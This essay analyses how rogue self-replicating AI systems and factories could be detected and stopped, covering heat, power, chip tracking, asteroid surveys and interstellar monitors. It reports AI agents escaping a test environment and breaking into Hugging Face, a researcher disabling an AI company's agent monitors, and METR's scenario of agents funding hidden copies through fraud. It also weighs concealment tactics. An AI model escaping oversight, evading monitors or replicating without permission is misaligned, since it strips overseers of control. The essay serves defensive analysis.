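Heat is the hardest trace to avoid, because nearly all the electricity a machine uses ends up as heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a satellite image of a 700-megawatt computing site in Texas that shows sources of heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Such coverage is patchy. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the satellite's camera had failed by the time its owner, the London company SatVu, released the image, and SatVu had no other satellite in orbit.

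A 3.5-megawatt seed that doubles every year, as in the earlier example, reaches 700 megawatts after 7.6 years. It then uses one five-thousandth of the world's electricity and needs more than 12 further years to catch up with rivals who don't grow. Even a sensor that detects only the largest sites would therefore give the other holders a long warning, provided that the factory stays on a single site. The owner could try to avoid detection by building 200 sites of 3.5 megawatts, each using about as much power as a large hospital, or by releasing the heat into a river or the sea.

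The largest data centres are conspicuous in other ways. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 football fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A few thousand workers need about two years to build it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds such sites from satellite images and building permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points to the massive chillers, which are hard to hide, and its *Methodology* adds that drones with thermal cameras can help show when a site starts running.

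Smaller sites are much easier to miss. Epoch AI admits in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

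Epoch AI's estimate of a site's cooling capacity can also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so a rogue holder could hide at a declared site instead of in a disused mine. If inspectors relied on cooling equipment alone, a holder could declare 500 megawatts at a site that used 1,000. The undeclared half would be over a hundred times larger than the 3.5-megawatt seed, and its heat and power lines would surprise nobody.

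Power companies can measure electricity use directly. A request for 100 megawatts gets individual attention almost anywhere, but a request for 3.5 megawatts usually doesn't. A site with its own generators avoids the power company, but others could still detect it. In a sunny place, solar panels produce very roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night. The seed would need about a third of a square kilometre of them, which anyone who buys satellite images could see. If it burned gas instead, the gas supplier would know.

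Mining attracts less suspicion. If the machines dig up ten tonnes of rock for each tonne of machinery they make, a 100-tonne factory that copies itself in a year needs 1,000 tonnes of rock, or a few dozen lorry loads. A thousand such factories need a million tonnes a year, about as much as a large quarry produces. Mining authorities and satellites can detect a quarry of that size, but it looks like any other quarry.

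Chips come from very few manufacturers, who know their first buyers but often lose track of the chips after a resale. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would be many times smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate.

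### Copies on other people's machines

A replicator that rents or steals computers does no construction or mining. Five thousand copies, each running on two chips, use about 14 megawatts in total, including cooling, but in data centres that already exist, so satellite images show no change. The people who might notice are the machines' owners, network operators and, if the replicator pays for its computers, cloud companies and banks.

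The network traffic from a replicator copying itself is unremarkable. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 54 gigabytes, about as much data as 18 hours of high-definition video. Many people download models of this size every day, and a replicator built on an open model can download its weights from a public website too.

Payments become easier to notice as the number of copies grows. At $2 per chip per hour, one copy on two chips costs $96 a day, and a thousand copies cost about $35 million a year. A cloud company would certainly notice a customer that large, but it might mistake the customer for a successful start-up. Copies running on hijacked computers involve no payments, and the owner would see only a slower machine or a higher electricity bill.

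However, each additional copy adds another chance of discovery. Suppose that each copy has only a 0.1% chance per week of attracting its host's attention. The chance that all 5,000 escape notice for a week is

(1 − 0.001)^5,000 ≈ 0.7%

Somebody will therefore find a copy almost immediately, but whether they report it matters more. An owner who finds a strange program may delete it without learning that owners elsewhere have found the same thing. If owners report what they find to a common centre, the centre can use one captured copy to tell everyone else what to look for.

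Scattered copies and hidden factories pose almost opposite detection problems. Each copy is easy to find, but the copies are hard to count and can multiply in hours or days. A factory in a mine may have no outsiders nearby to notice it, but it is slow to multiply, and finding it reveals a large part of the operation.

### Ten rogue clusters in a million

Suppose the world has a million computing clusters (groups of machines that work together), ten of which are running a rogue replicator. A test gives the right answer 99% of the time, for rogue and innocent clusters alike. On average it flags 9.9 of the ten rogue clusters, but also 1% of the 999,990 innocent ones, or about 10,000. An inspector who visits a flagged cluster has about a one in a thousand chance of finding a replicator there.

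A second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's leaves about 9.8 rogue clusters and 100 innocent ones. A third such test leaves about 9.7 and 1. But errors often have a common cause. A company developing an unusual AI system may have strange traffic, strange purchases and high power use all at once. If half of the 10,000 innocent clusters look suspicious on every test, adding more tests will not bring the false alarms below 5,000.

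Investigators then have to work through the list. A hundred teams that each clear one cluster a day need 100 days for 10,000 clusters. A factory with a doubling time of one year grows by 21% in that time, so the delay does little harm. Software has to be investigated at software speed, because a worm that doubles every 1.6 days, as the research worm did in its small test network, could double more than 60 times in those 100 days if it didn't run out of machines first.

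Inspectors could test only the largest 5,000 clusters, which would produce about 50 false alarms, but they would miss a replicator on any smaller cluster. Similarly, a test that detects fainter traces usually flags more innocent people.

### Agents inside AI companies

An AI company can search for a rogue replicator much more easily than an international inspectorate can, because it controls the machines and can read what is on them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how well such a search would work at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

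METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents in use between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

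One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. This matters because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and companies can monitor that reasoning. METR also found the agents noticeably weaker at stealth than at engineering.

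METR acknowledges that its evidence has limits. Any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its private information, and companies could have such information removed from the public report. METR says the removals it challenged depended partly on its need for good relations with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

The conclusion about hiding applies to a company that is already investigating, so somebody has to become suspicious first. It barely applies to a holder who orders its own agents to multiply, because that holder won't investigate itself.

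### The July 2026 break-in

A few months later, AI agents at one of these companies, OpenAI, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July 2026 and says its agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity test. The agents began reaching the internet on 8 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July.

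Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring and announced it on 16 July. At that point it did not know which model had driven the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. It concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

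Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents in a test. The staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents use the internet when they were not allowed to.

Nine days passed between the start of the compromise and the discovery of its source. In that time, a population of programs that doubles every 1.6 days grows almost fiftyfold, while a factory that doubles every year grows by less than 2%.

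Hugging Face also used AI agents to investigate. They analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An inspectorate with 10,000 alarms to clear would need to arrange similar help in advance.

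### What hidden nuclear sites suggest

For hidden factories, the closest precedent is the concealed nuclear plant. These four cases give a rough idea of how long a state can keep a large building project secret:

| Site | Construction began | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | About 1958 | American intelligence identified it in late 1960 |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | An exile group revealed it in August 2002 |
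| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | Israel obtained photographs from inside in 2007 |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | Western leaders announced it in September 2009 |

The delays range from about two to six years. The real delay for Fordow was shorter, since American officials said they had known of the site for some time before the announcement. A factory that doubles every year grows 4-fold to 64-fold in two to six years, so the 3.5-megawatt seed would reach 14 to 224 megawatts. Even at 224 megawatts, it would need about 14 more years to match its rivals, assuming they did not grow.

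A list of discovered sites leaves out any that nobody has found. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, took them apart, and confirmed their existence only in 1993. Other governments had suspected a weapons programme but did not stop it. If a rogue holder needs only a small force to win, as Herd assumes, a delay that long before confirmation could be fatal.

States have also hidden work inside places outsiders were already watching. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly worked on enriching uranium at Tuwaitha, a complex that the International Atomic Energy Agency had been inspecting regularly. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at its Yongbyon complex with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors had left Yongbyon only in April 2009. Satellites could photograph the building's roof but not the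 work under it, and a declared data centre would present the same difficulty.

In some ways, nuclear plants are easier to identify than replicators. Uranium work can leave particles that inspectors collect by wiping surfaces, and a laboratory can tell from them whether the uranium was enriched. Inspectors can't tell what a factory is for in the same way from its steel, copper and computer chips. People with inside knowledge also helped expose the nuclear sites at Al Kibar and Natanz, and a factory run by machines might have no such people. However, a replicator is dangerous because it keeps doubling, which a nuclear plant doesn't need to do, and it would have to give up that growth to stay small enough to hide.

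### Keeping track of chips

Since a hidden factory will probably depend on imported chips for years, several researchers want to follow the chips instead of searching for the factory. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a system for checking rules on the training of large AI models:

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
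2. Developers keep records of each training run, which let them prove how they arrived at those weights.
3. Governments monitor the chip supply, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of untracked chips.

Inspectors could probably detect a large forbidden training run by checking a small random sample of registered chips, but a small run would require a much larger sample. If a run used 10,000 of a million registered chips, a random sample of 459 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it used only ten, inspectors would need to sample about 369,000 for the same chance.

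Shavit acknowledges that parts of the system depend on unsolved technical problems, including how to prove securely that training records are genuine. The proposal deliberately excludes consumer devices, so it would not cover a small model on household hardware. It also concerns only training, and someone who already has a capable model can copy it and run it on hidden chips without training another.

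*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, explores a simpler check on where chips are. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can't be further away than

100 × t kilometres

because the signal has to travel both ways. An answer after five milliseconds therefore places the chip within 500 kilometres. A slow answer proves much less, since it could come from a distant chip or a busy network. The method also fails if somebody extracts the key and lets another machine answer in the chip's place.

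A chip in a disused mine would probably not respond, so it would look the same as a broken one. If there were five million registered chips and 2% failed or were retired each year, 100,000 would stop responding annually. Moving 10,000 working chips into the mine would raise that number to 110,000. Inspectors could tell the two groups apart by requiring owners to hand in failed and retired chips, which would cost little compared with the price of new ones. This rule would not cover chips that smugglers bought before registration began.

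### The price of watching everyone

Chip records can't reveal a replicator that spreads through ordinary computers, so some proposals involve much broader monitoring. Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs and the people who direct them. The coalition would have to watch what programs people run, and perhaps their purchases and messages, since a replicator could use any of these. Herd writes that a world without privacy would not be a nice outcome, but that people probably shouldn't ignore the option.

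False alarms would make the intrusion worse. If the test in the earlier example ran every month, inspectors would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent clusters each time. If it covered ten billion phones, computers and household devices instead of a million clusters, it would flag about 100 million innocent ones. Officials investigating these alarms could also read the files of journalists, rival companies and political opponents.

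Herd mentions computer scientist Steve Omohundro's suggestion that a good enough system of encryption might allow such surveillance without a general loss of privacy, but doesn't know whether this is possible. Cryptographers have some of the tools, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a computer's owner could run an agreed test on the machine's activity and prove to inspectors that the test had found no replicator, without revealing anything else.

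Doing this everywhere would require a great deal of computing, because producing such a proof usually takes far more than the calculation it checks. The proof would show only that the owner ran the test correctly on certain records, so a dishonest owner could supply records that leave out the replicator, unless tamper-resistant hardware produced them.

Encryption also can't make the test more accurate. When a machine fails, somebody has to find out why, and that may mean opening the owner's files. Encrypted monitoring could protect the owners of the 990,000 or so clusters that pass, but the 10,000 innocent owners whose clusters fail would still lose some privacy. The holders could limit this loss by agreeing in advance on who may open the files, what they may look for, and when they must delete what they find. An unregistered machine would send no proof, so inspectors would still need satellites,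 power records and chip counts to find it.

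## Detecting a rogue replicator beyond Earth

No neighbours, customs officers or power company would notice a factory on an asteroid, but its owner would first have to get the equipment there. Even the smaller of the two Moon plans that Clark quotes involves launching 12 tonnes of equipment. Several governments track large objects that reach orbit, so a rogue holder would probably have to disguise its seed as part of a declared mission, and do the same with later shipments whenever the factory needed more chips. If the disguise worked, the other holders would have to search for the factory with telescopes, which would be difficult because astronomers have not yet found most of the places where it could be.

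### Unlisted asteroids

Astronomers have searched hardest for near-Earth asteroids because those might hit us. About 25,000 of them are larger than 140 metres across, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*, and astronomers have found fewer than half. Particle.news' *NASA Warns 15,000 Medium Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Untracked* gives NASA's count of those found as 11,493, including 876 larger than a kilometre. Most estimates put the total above a kilometre at slightly under 1,000, so astronomers have found roughly nine in ten of the largest.

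Small asteroids matter because a replicator needs little rock. In the earlier mining example, a 100-tonne factory needs only 1,000 tonnes of rock to copy itself. The last column below assumes that rock weighs two tonnes per cubic metre and contains all the elements the factory needs, though many asteroids would lack some of them.

| Diameter | Near-Earth asteroids of this size or larger already found | Factories the rock could supply |
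|---|---|---|
| 1 km | about nine in ten | 1 million |
| 140 m | fewer than half | 2,900 |
| 50 m | a small minority | 130 |
| 10 m | almost none | 1 |

NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to find more near-Earth asteroids. It will detect the heat of asteroids that are too dark for ordinary telescopes or appear too close to the Sun. Grav and Mainzer (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, estimated that astronomers had found about 38% of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres, and expected this to reach about 76% by the end of the telescope's five-year survey. Without the telescope, finding 90% would take another 30 years at the current rate, according to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*.

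NASA's space telescope for finding near-Earth objects will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile will also search for them, and *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) forecasts that its survey will find about 72% of those over 140 metres.

Both surveys will do much worse with smaller objects. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) reports a simulation in which, among asteroids that pass near the Sun, the telescope found over 90% of those a few hundred metres across but only a small share of those 50 metres across. Even a 76% complete list would leave out about 6,000 asteroids larger than 140 metres. A rogue holder would have to discover one of these privately before using it, but any holder able to build a self-replicating factory could presumably build a good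 telescope.

A rogue replicator could also settle on a catalogued asteroid, where it might go unnoticed. An asteroid appears to a survey telescope as a moving point of light, whether or not there is a factory on it. The main belt between Mars and Jupiter contains over a million asteroids larger than a kilometre, far more than anyone has examined. A good catalogue can still help inspectors detect changes because it records each asteroid's earlier brightness and temperature.

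### Looking for machines

A few scientists have considered how to search for machines in the solar system, though the machines they have in mind are alien. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, asked how confident anyone can be that a region contains no probe between one and ten metres across. Let s be the share of the region that people have searched in enough detail to see such a probe, and let Θ be the odds, before any search, that the region is empty. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the region is empty is

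Θ / (Θ + 1 − s)

They mostly used even odds (Θ = 1). Their rough estimates of s then give these results:

| Region | Share searched | Chance that it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70–100% | 77–100% |
| The Moon | at most 50% | at most 67% |
| Mars | at most 10% | at most 53% |
| Asteroid belt and Kuiper belt | at most 0.1% | 50% |

The 50% in the last row is the starting assumption, which a search of a thousandth of the region barely changes, so it is not evidence that alien probes are likely. Inspectors who suspect a rogue factory can use the same formula. If they start by assuming a 10% chance that there is one in the asteroid belt, searching half the belt without finding it lowers the chance to about 5%, and searching nine-tenths lowers it to about 1%. But a replicator could move into a region after the inspectors have left, so they would have to keep searching.

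Some of these figures are out of date. Ellery wrote in 2022 that a spacecraft had mapped the Moon at half-metre resolution and that nobody had found an artefact, although caves left by ancient lava remained unexplored. Progress elsewhere has been slow, and *A glint in the eye* (2021) mentions very few observing programmes that have looked for artefacts in the solar system.

Sharper pictures might not be enough. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu point out that a ten-metre satellite and a ten-metre boulder would look alike in images of the Moon, and they suggest looking for unusual temperatures or minerals instead. They leave out deliberately camouflaged probes, which a rogue holder would use.

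Inspecting asteroids closely would take a large fleet. Ellery cites an estimate of around 10,000 candidates among the dark, carbon-rich asteroids, and says that seeing human-sized artefacts on them would require a resolution of ten centimetres. Only a visiting spacecraft could take such pictures. If each visit took a year including travel, a hundred spacecraft would need a century. Ellery also argues that a self-replicating machine must be fairly large and therefore hard to conceal. This is less reassuring about a seed that has not yet started replicating than about a working factory.

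### Why a factory glows

Energy doesn't disappear when a machine uses it, so a factory in space gives off as much heat as the same factory would on Earth. Space has no air or water to carry the heat away, so the factory eventually has to radiate it, mostly as infrared light, or eject hot material.

Asteroids also radiate heat, because sunlight warms them. The power that an asteroid absorbs, in watts, is

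H = (1,361 / d²) × (1 − a) × πD² / 4

Here 1,361 is the power of sunlight, in watts per square metre, at Earth's distance from the Sun. The asteroid is d times as far from the Sun as Earth is, has a diameter of D metres, and reflects a fraction a of the light. For a 1-kilometre asteroid with d = 2.7 and a = 0.1, the absorbed power H is about 0.13 gigawatts. In a steady state, the asteroid radiates the same amount.

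A factory using 1 gigawatt from its own reactor would raise the asteroid's total heat output to 1.13 gigawatts, more than eight times the natural amount. If the heat spread evenly, the asteroid's average temperature would rise from about −108 °C to about 10 °C. Warmer objects radiate a larger share of their heat at shorter wavelengths, so the asteroid would become about 90 times as bright at a wavelength of 8 micrometres. According to Universe Today, NEO Surveyor will measure temperature by comparing two infrared wavelengths. An asteroid that warm would be very conspicuous so far from the Sun.

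A 10-kilometre asteroid absorbs a hundred times as much sunlight as a 1-kilometre one. The same factory would add about 8% to its heat and warm it by about 3 °C. Astronomers could easily miss that, because a 10% error in their estimate of the asteroid's diameter would change the heat they expected by about 20%. On Ceres, about 940 kilometres across, a factory using as much electricity as the whole world does today would add about 3% to the heat. On large bodies, inspectors would therefore have to look for hot spots on the surface instead of measuring total heat.

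### Ways to hide the heat

A small factory could run on sunlight that the asteroid would have absorbed anyway. If solar panels turned 20% of the light into electricity, covering an eighth of a 1-kilometre asteroid's sunlit disc would power the 3.5-megawatt seed from the earlier example. The total heat would hardly change, though the panels might alter the asteroid's colour. After three doublings, the factory would need panels across the whole disc. Reaching a gigawatt would take about 27 square kilometres of panels, 34 times the disc's area.

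Burying the factory can delay the appearance of its heat for years. Suppose that a seed factory starts at 3.5 megawatts and doubles its power use every year, and that the machines spread their heat evenly through the asteroid and let the rock warm by 100 °C. A 1-kilometre asteroid could store all the heat for about nine years, by which time the factory would be using nearly 2 gigawatts. A 10-kilometre asteroid could do so for about 19 years, by which time the factory would be using half as much electricity as the world does today.

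Rock conducts heat so slowly that it takes roughly 300 years to pass through 100 metres. This keeps the surface cool but traps heat around the machines, so a buried factory would need a huge network of pipes to spread it. With pipes every ten metres, the smaller asteroid would need about 5,000 kilometres of pipe and the larger one about 5 million. The factory would also need solar panels on the surface or another source of power, and asteroids contain only traces of uranium. Even so, inspectors shouldn't assume that a large asteroid with a normal temperature is empty.

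A replicator could also stay small on each asteroid and spread to many. If it added no more than 10% to each asteroid's natural heat, it could use 13 megawatts on an asteroid one kilometre across. About 270,000 such sites would match the world's electricity use, and the main belt has enough asteroids for that. But travelling slows growth. If each factory makes one copy a year and the copy takes two years to reach its new site, the doubling time rises from one year to about 1.8 years, so twenty doublings take 36 years instead of 20. Each trip also gives astronomers another chance to see an engine firing.

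Hiding further from the Sun makes a replicator fainter from Earth, but its heat stands out more against the natural heat of the object it occupies. At forty times Earth's distance, a 1-kilometre object absorbs only about 0.6 megawatts of sunlight, so the 3.5-megawatt seed would make it radiate almost seven times its natural heat. From Earth, however, the same source of heat looks several hundred times fainter there than in the main belt at its closest. Inspectors might see the anomaly easily with large telescopes but would see nothing with small ones.

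Finally, a factory can point its heat away from likely observers. Earth always appears within 22 degrees of the Sun when seen from an asteroid 2.7 times as far from the Sun, so radiators that faced away from the Sun would never face Earth. They wouldn't face NEO Surveyor either, since it will be only about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth.

Telescopes on the other side of the asteroid belt, and others high above and below the plane of the planets, would remove this hiding place. If four telescopes surrounded an asteroid at the corners of a pyramid, at least one could always see a radiator facing half the sky. The factory could squeeze its heat into a narrower beam, but only with large mirrors. A gigawatt radiator at room temperature needs about 2 square kilometres of surface, and confining its heat to within 10 degrees of one direction would take an opening 33 times as large. Other telescopes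 might still see sunlight reflecting off the mirrors.

Inspectors therefore have a good chance of finding a large factory on a small asteroid by its heat, but a much poorer chance of finding a young factory. Measurements over many years would work better than a single survey because a replicator's heat keeps growing. Ellery describes a proposal to search for swarms of microscopic alien probes by looking for infrared light that increases exponentially. Few natural sources would double in brightness at regular intervals for years.

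### Old news from other stars

Light from a star ten light-years away shows what was happening there ten years ago, and better telescopes can't reduce this delay. A factory that doubles every year would grow 1,024-fold in that time, and any ship sent to stop it would take much longer to arrive than the light did.

They would also have trouble seeing the factory. Suppose astronomers could detect an industry around a distant star once it used 1% of the star's light. For a star like the Sun, the 3.5-megawatt seed would have to double 60 times to reach that size. By then it would be using about a trillion times as much power as the world's electricity supply. Dust from mining would not help much either, because research that Ellery cites found that around other stars it would be indistinguishable from natural dust.

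Anyone who wants to stop a replicator at another star while it is small must therefore already have monitors there. The monitors, whether machines or people with machines, would need to be able to decide what to do without waiting years for instructions.

Stone set out what such a system would have to achieve in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Since small chances of disaster accumulate across many independent star systems, Stone argues that a galactic government would have to meet six requirements:

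1. It spreads ahead of settlers, or at least with them, everywhere that civilisation can reach.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-ending catastrophe or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing them, or can call on that power.
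6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of their government.

Stone remarks that the third, fourth and fifth requirements basically describe God, and concludes that people might need to create a superintelligence before they settle other stars. But the list covers every conceivable danger. A system that only had to prevent rogue replicators would need to recognise unauthorised mining, manufacturing and copying before a factory outgrew the force available to destroy it, but it would not need to know all the physics of the universe. That is a much easier task, though such a narrow monitor could fail against a replicator that used unfamiliar technology.

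The first requirement is urgent because a single ship could begin a chain of settlements that no monitor had visited. Stone would therefore prefer to delay interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern it. The essay cites a median forecast of 2248 for a crewed mission, from the prediction site Metaculus, but uncrewed replicators could leave sooner.

A monitor might still overtake a ship that left early. A ship travelling at 5% of the speed of light takes 200 years to cover ten light-years. A monitor that left a century later at half the speed of light would arrive 80 years before the ship. Stone expects catching up would probably work, but worries that settlers might refuse to join the system and be able to defend themselves. A self-replicating probe that kept changing course would be harder to catch than a ship with a known destination.

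### Could the monitors stay honest?

A common answer to Stone is that trustworthy AI systems could travel with the settlers and stop them from building anything too dangerous. Stone considers a version of this in a follow-up essay, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*. If the same AI systems ran every settlement, the settlements would all act in much the same way, so adding more would add few independent chances of disaster.

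A monitor could check each new copy of itself with the numerical fingerprints described earlier, and it could also correct errors that build up in storage. Suppose that each stored bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping on any given day. The monitor keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day. An error lasts only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

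10 × (10⁻⁹)³ = 10⁻²⁶

A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each would then have about a one in 600,000 chance of acquiring a lasting error in a million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently and that the machinery comparing them works properly.

A monitor that was flawed at launch remains untrustworthy even if its software stays intact. As with probes, exact copying also prevents a monitor from learning, so settlers would eventually invent ways to fool it. Engineers could let it learn safely if they could store its goals separately from its knowledge and lock only the goals, but today's neural networks don't separate the two cleanly.

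Settlers could also attack the monitor. They would share a star system with it for centuries and might have time to take a monitor apart and find a weakness. Several monitors could guard one another if they were not all alike. Suppose three monitors at a star each have an independent 1% chance per century of being taken over, and a decision needs two of the three. The chance of losing the majority is then about 0.03% per century.

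Among a million settled stars, that still means about 300 failures a century. If the three monitors were identical, a trick that worked on one would probably work on the others, and there would be up to 10,000 failures a century. A failure would become a disaster only if somebody used it to build a dangerous replicator before the remaining monitor, or those at neighbouring stars, could respond.

Identical monitors are easier to check, because each can compare the others' software with its own, but they are more likely to share a weakness than monitors with different designs. One compromise would be to give several designs the same narrow rules, let any of them raise an alarm, and require a majority before they use force. This would cause more false alarms, but a single faulty monitor couldn't attack an innocent settlement.

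A weaker monitor might be enough. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes Jacob Watts, who imagines a distributed system that immediately deletes everything irrelevant to the danger and has little power beyond alerting others. This would protect privacy better and give a corrupt monitor less to abuse. It works only if someone close enough to help can act on the warning.

### Who would give the orders?

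Stone admits that the governance system sounds authoritarian. The follow-up essay discusses an enforcer that limits how many resources each civilisation may own and keeps enough for itself to defeat any that exceed the limit. A council might oversee the enforcer, but Stone warns that the enforcer could become corrupt, drift away from its original values, or cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Alternatively, civilisations could enforce the limit on one another, as in the argument that ninety-nine holders can restrain one. Stone expects some of them to reject the limit eventually and combine their resources, because even rare disagreements would happen often among billions of civilisations.

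Whoever writes the monitors' rules before launch would have power that lasts longer than any government's has. If one party wrote the rules in secret, it could include an instruction to favour its own settlers, and the monitors would preserve that instruction unchanged for a million years.

Updates raise a similar problem. Stone suggests that a central location could send news of new dangers to AI systems at each star, but notes that the centre would be a dangerous single point of failure. Anyone who captured it could send a malicious update to every star at the speed of light. Monitors that accepted no updates would be safe from such an attack, but nobody could correct a mistake in their rules.

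The hundred holders could share control of the monitors by each keeping a secret key, and the monitors would accept an update only if at least 67 holders had signed it. No single holder could then take over the monitors, but any 34 could block the repair of a dangerous fault. The holders would also need a rule for replacing the keys of holders that no longer existed, since the monitors might still be enforcing the agreement long after all the original hundred were gone.

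## Stopping a rogue replicator once it is found

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. Stopping a self-replicator is harder than cutting an ordinary machine's power or blowing it up, because defenders have to disable every copy that could restart the spread, and do so faster than new copies appear.

### Removing copies faster than they appear

Suppose a thousand copies are running, their number grows by 10% a day, and defenders can remove 120 a day. On the first day the copies make 100 new ones, so their number falls by 20. With fewer copies left to reproduce, the number falls by slightly more each day, and the defenders remove the last copy on the nineteenth day. If the defenders start two days later, they face 1,210 copies, which make 121 new ones a day. Removing 120 a day is then not enough, and the number of copies grows by more each day.

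The number of copies falls only if

K > g × N

where K is how many copies the defenders remove per day, g is the daily growth rate and N is the number of copies. In this example the defenders win if they start below 1,200 copies and lose if they start above it. Breakdowns also count as removals. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of replications.

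Deleting almost all the copies achieves little. If defenders delete 99.9% of 5,000 copies, the remaining five would grow back to 5,000 in 16 days at the research worm's average doubling time of 1.6 days. Defenders may also miss copies that aren't running, because model weights on a disc in a drawer produce no heat or network traffic. If the replicator uses an open model, anyone can download the weights again. Defenders therefore have to delete the copies they find and also lower g, by repairing the flaws that let copies in and securing the chips that copies run on.

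### METR's rogue replication scenario

In November 2024, METR described how a population of AI agents might grow and survive without any human owner:

1. The weights of a capable model get loose, because the developer publishes them, somebody steals them, or agents copy them out.
2. The agents earn money. METR's example is email fraud in which the sender poses as a manager or supplier. It estimated that 5% of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
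3. They spend the money on chips, either through shell companies or by buying ordinary gaming hardware, and start more copies.
4. They spread the copies over many small, hidden computing clusters, so that no single raid can end the operation.
5. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

At the chip prices in the earlier example, $200 million a year would pay for more than 5,000 copies.

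METR found no decisive barrier to rogue replication. After talking to experts, it concluded that AI agents that competently used known anonymity methods could probably hide most of their clusters from the authorities. Finding some of the clusters would not be enough, because if police closed a third of them each year, the rest would have to grow by only half to make up the loss.

METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority than others, because it was unclear how much large-scale replication would add to the danger. A population of agents can be very hard to eradicate and still be too weak to take over anything important without much greater abilities, far more computing power, or a role in something like a military system. The agents' position might also worsen over time, since chipmakers and cloud companies would become more careful about whom they supplied once they knew about the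 problem.

Those reasons apply to agents that have to support themselves. The other holders can't expect a replicator to run out of money if one of the hundred is paying for its chips and electricity.

### How well people have removed computer worms

The best evidence about removing software from millions of computers comes from botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under one controller. One of the largest grew out of Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009.

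*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes the contest that followed. Every day, each computer infected with Conficker checked 250 new internet addresses for instructions. The worm's creators had to register only one of these, while the defenders had to block them all. A coalition of companies and researchers mostly succeeded, but made small mistakes on two occasions in March 2009. The worm's creators used these mistakes to upgrade part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The coalition still cut them off from most of the botnet. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the containment took almost a year.

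The clean-up was much less successful. More than five million computers still carried the worm at the start of 2011, and nearly a million did in 2014, years after its creators had abandoned it. Asghari and colleagues found that in the median country the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, about 18% of the machines infected at the peak, around the end of 2010, were still infected in September 2014. Getting from a million infected machines to one would take about 30 years.

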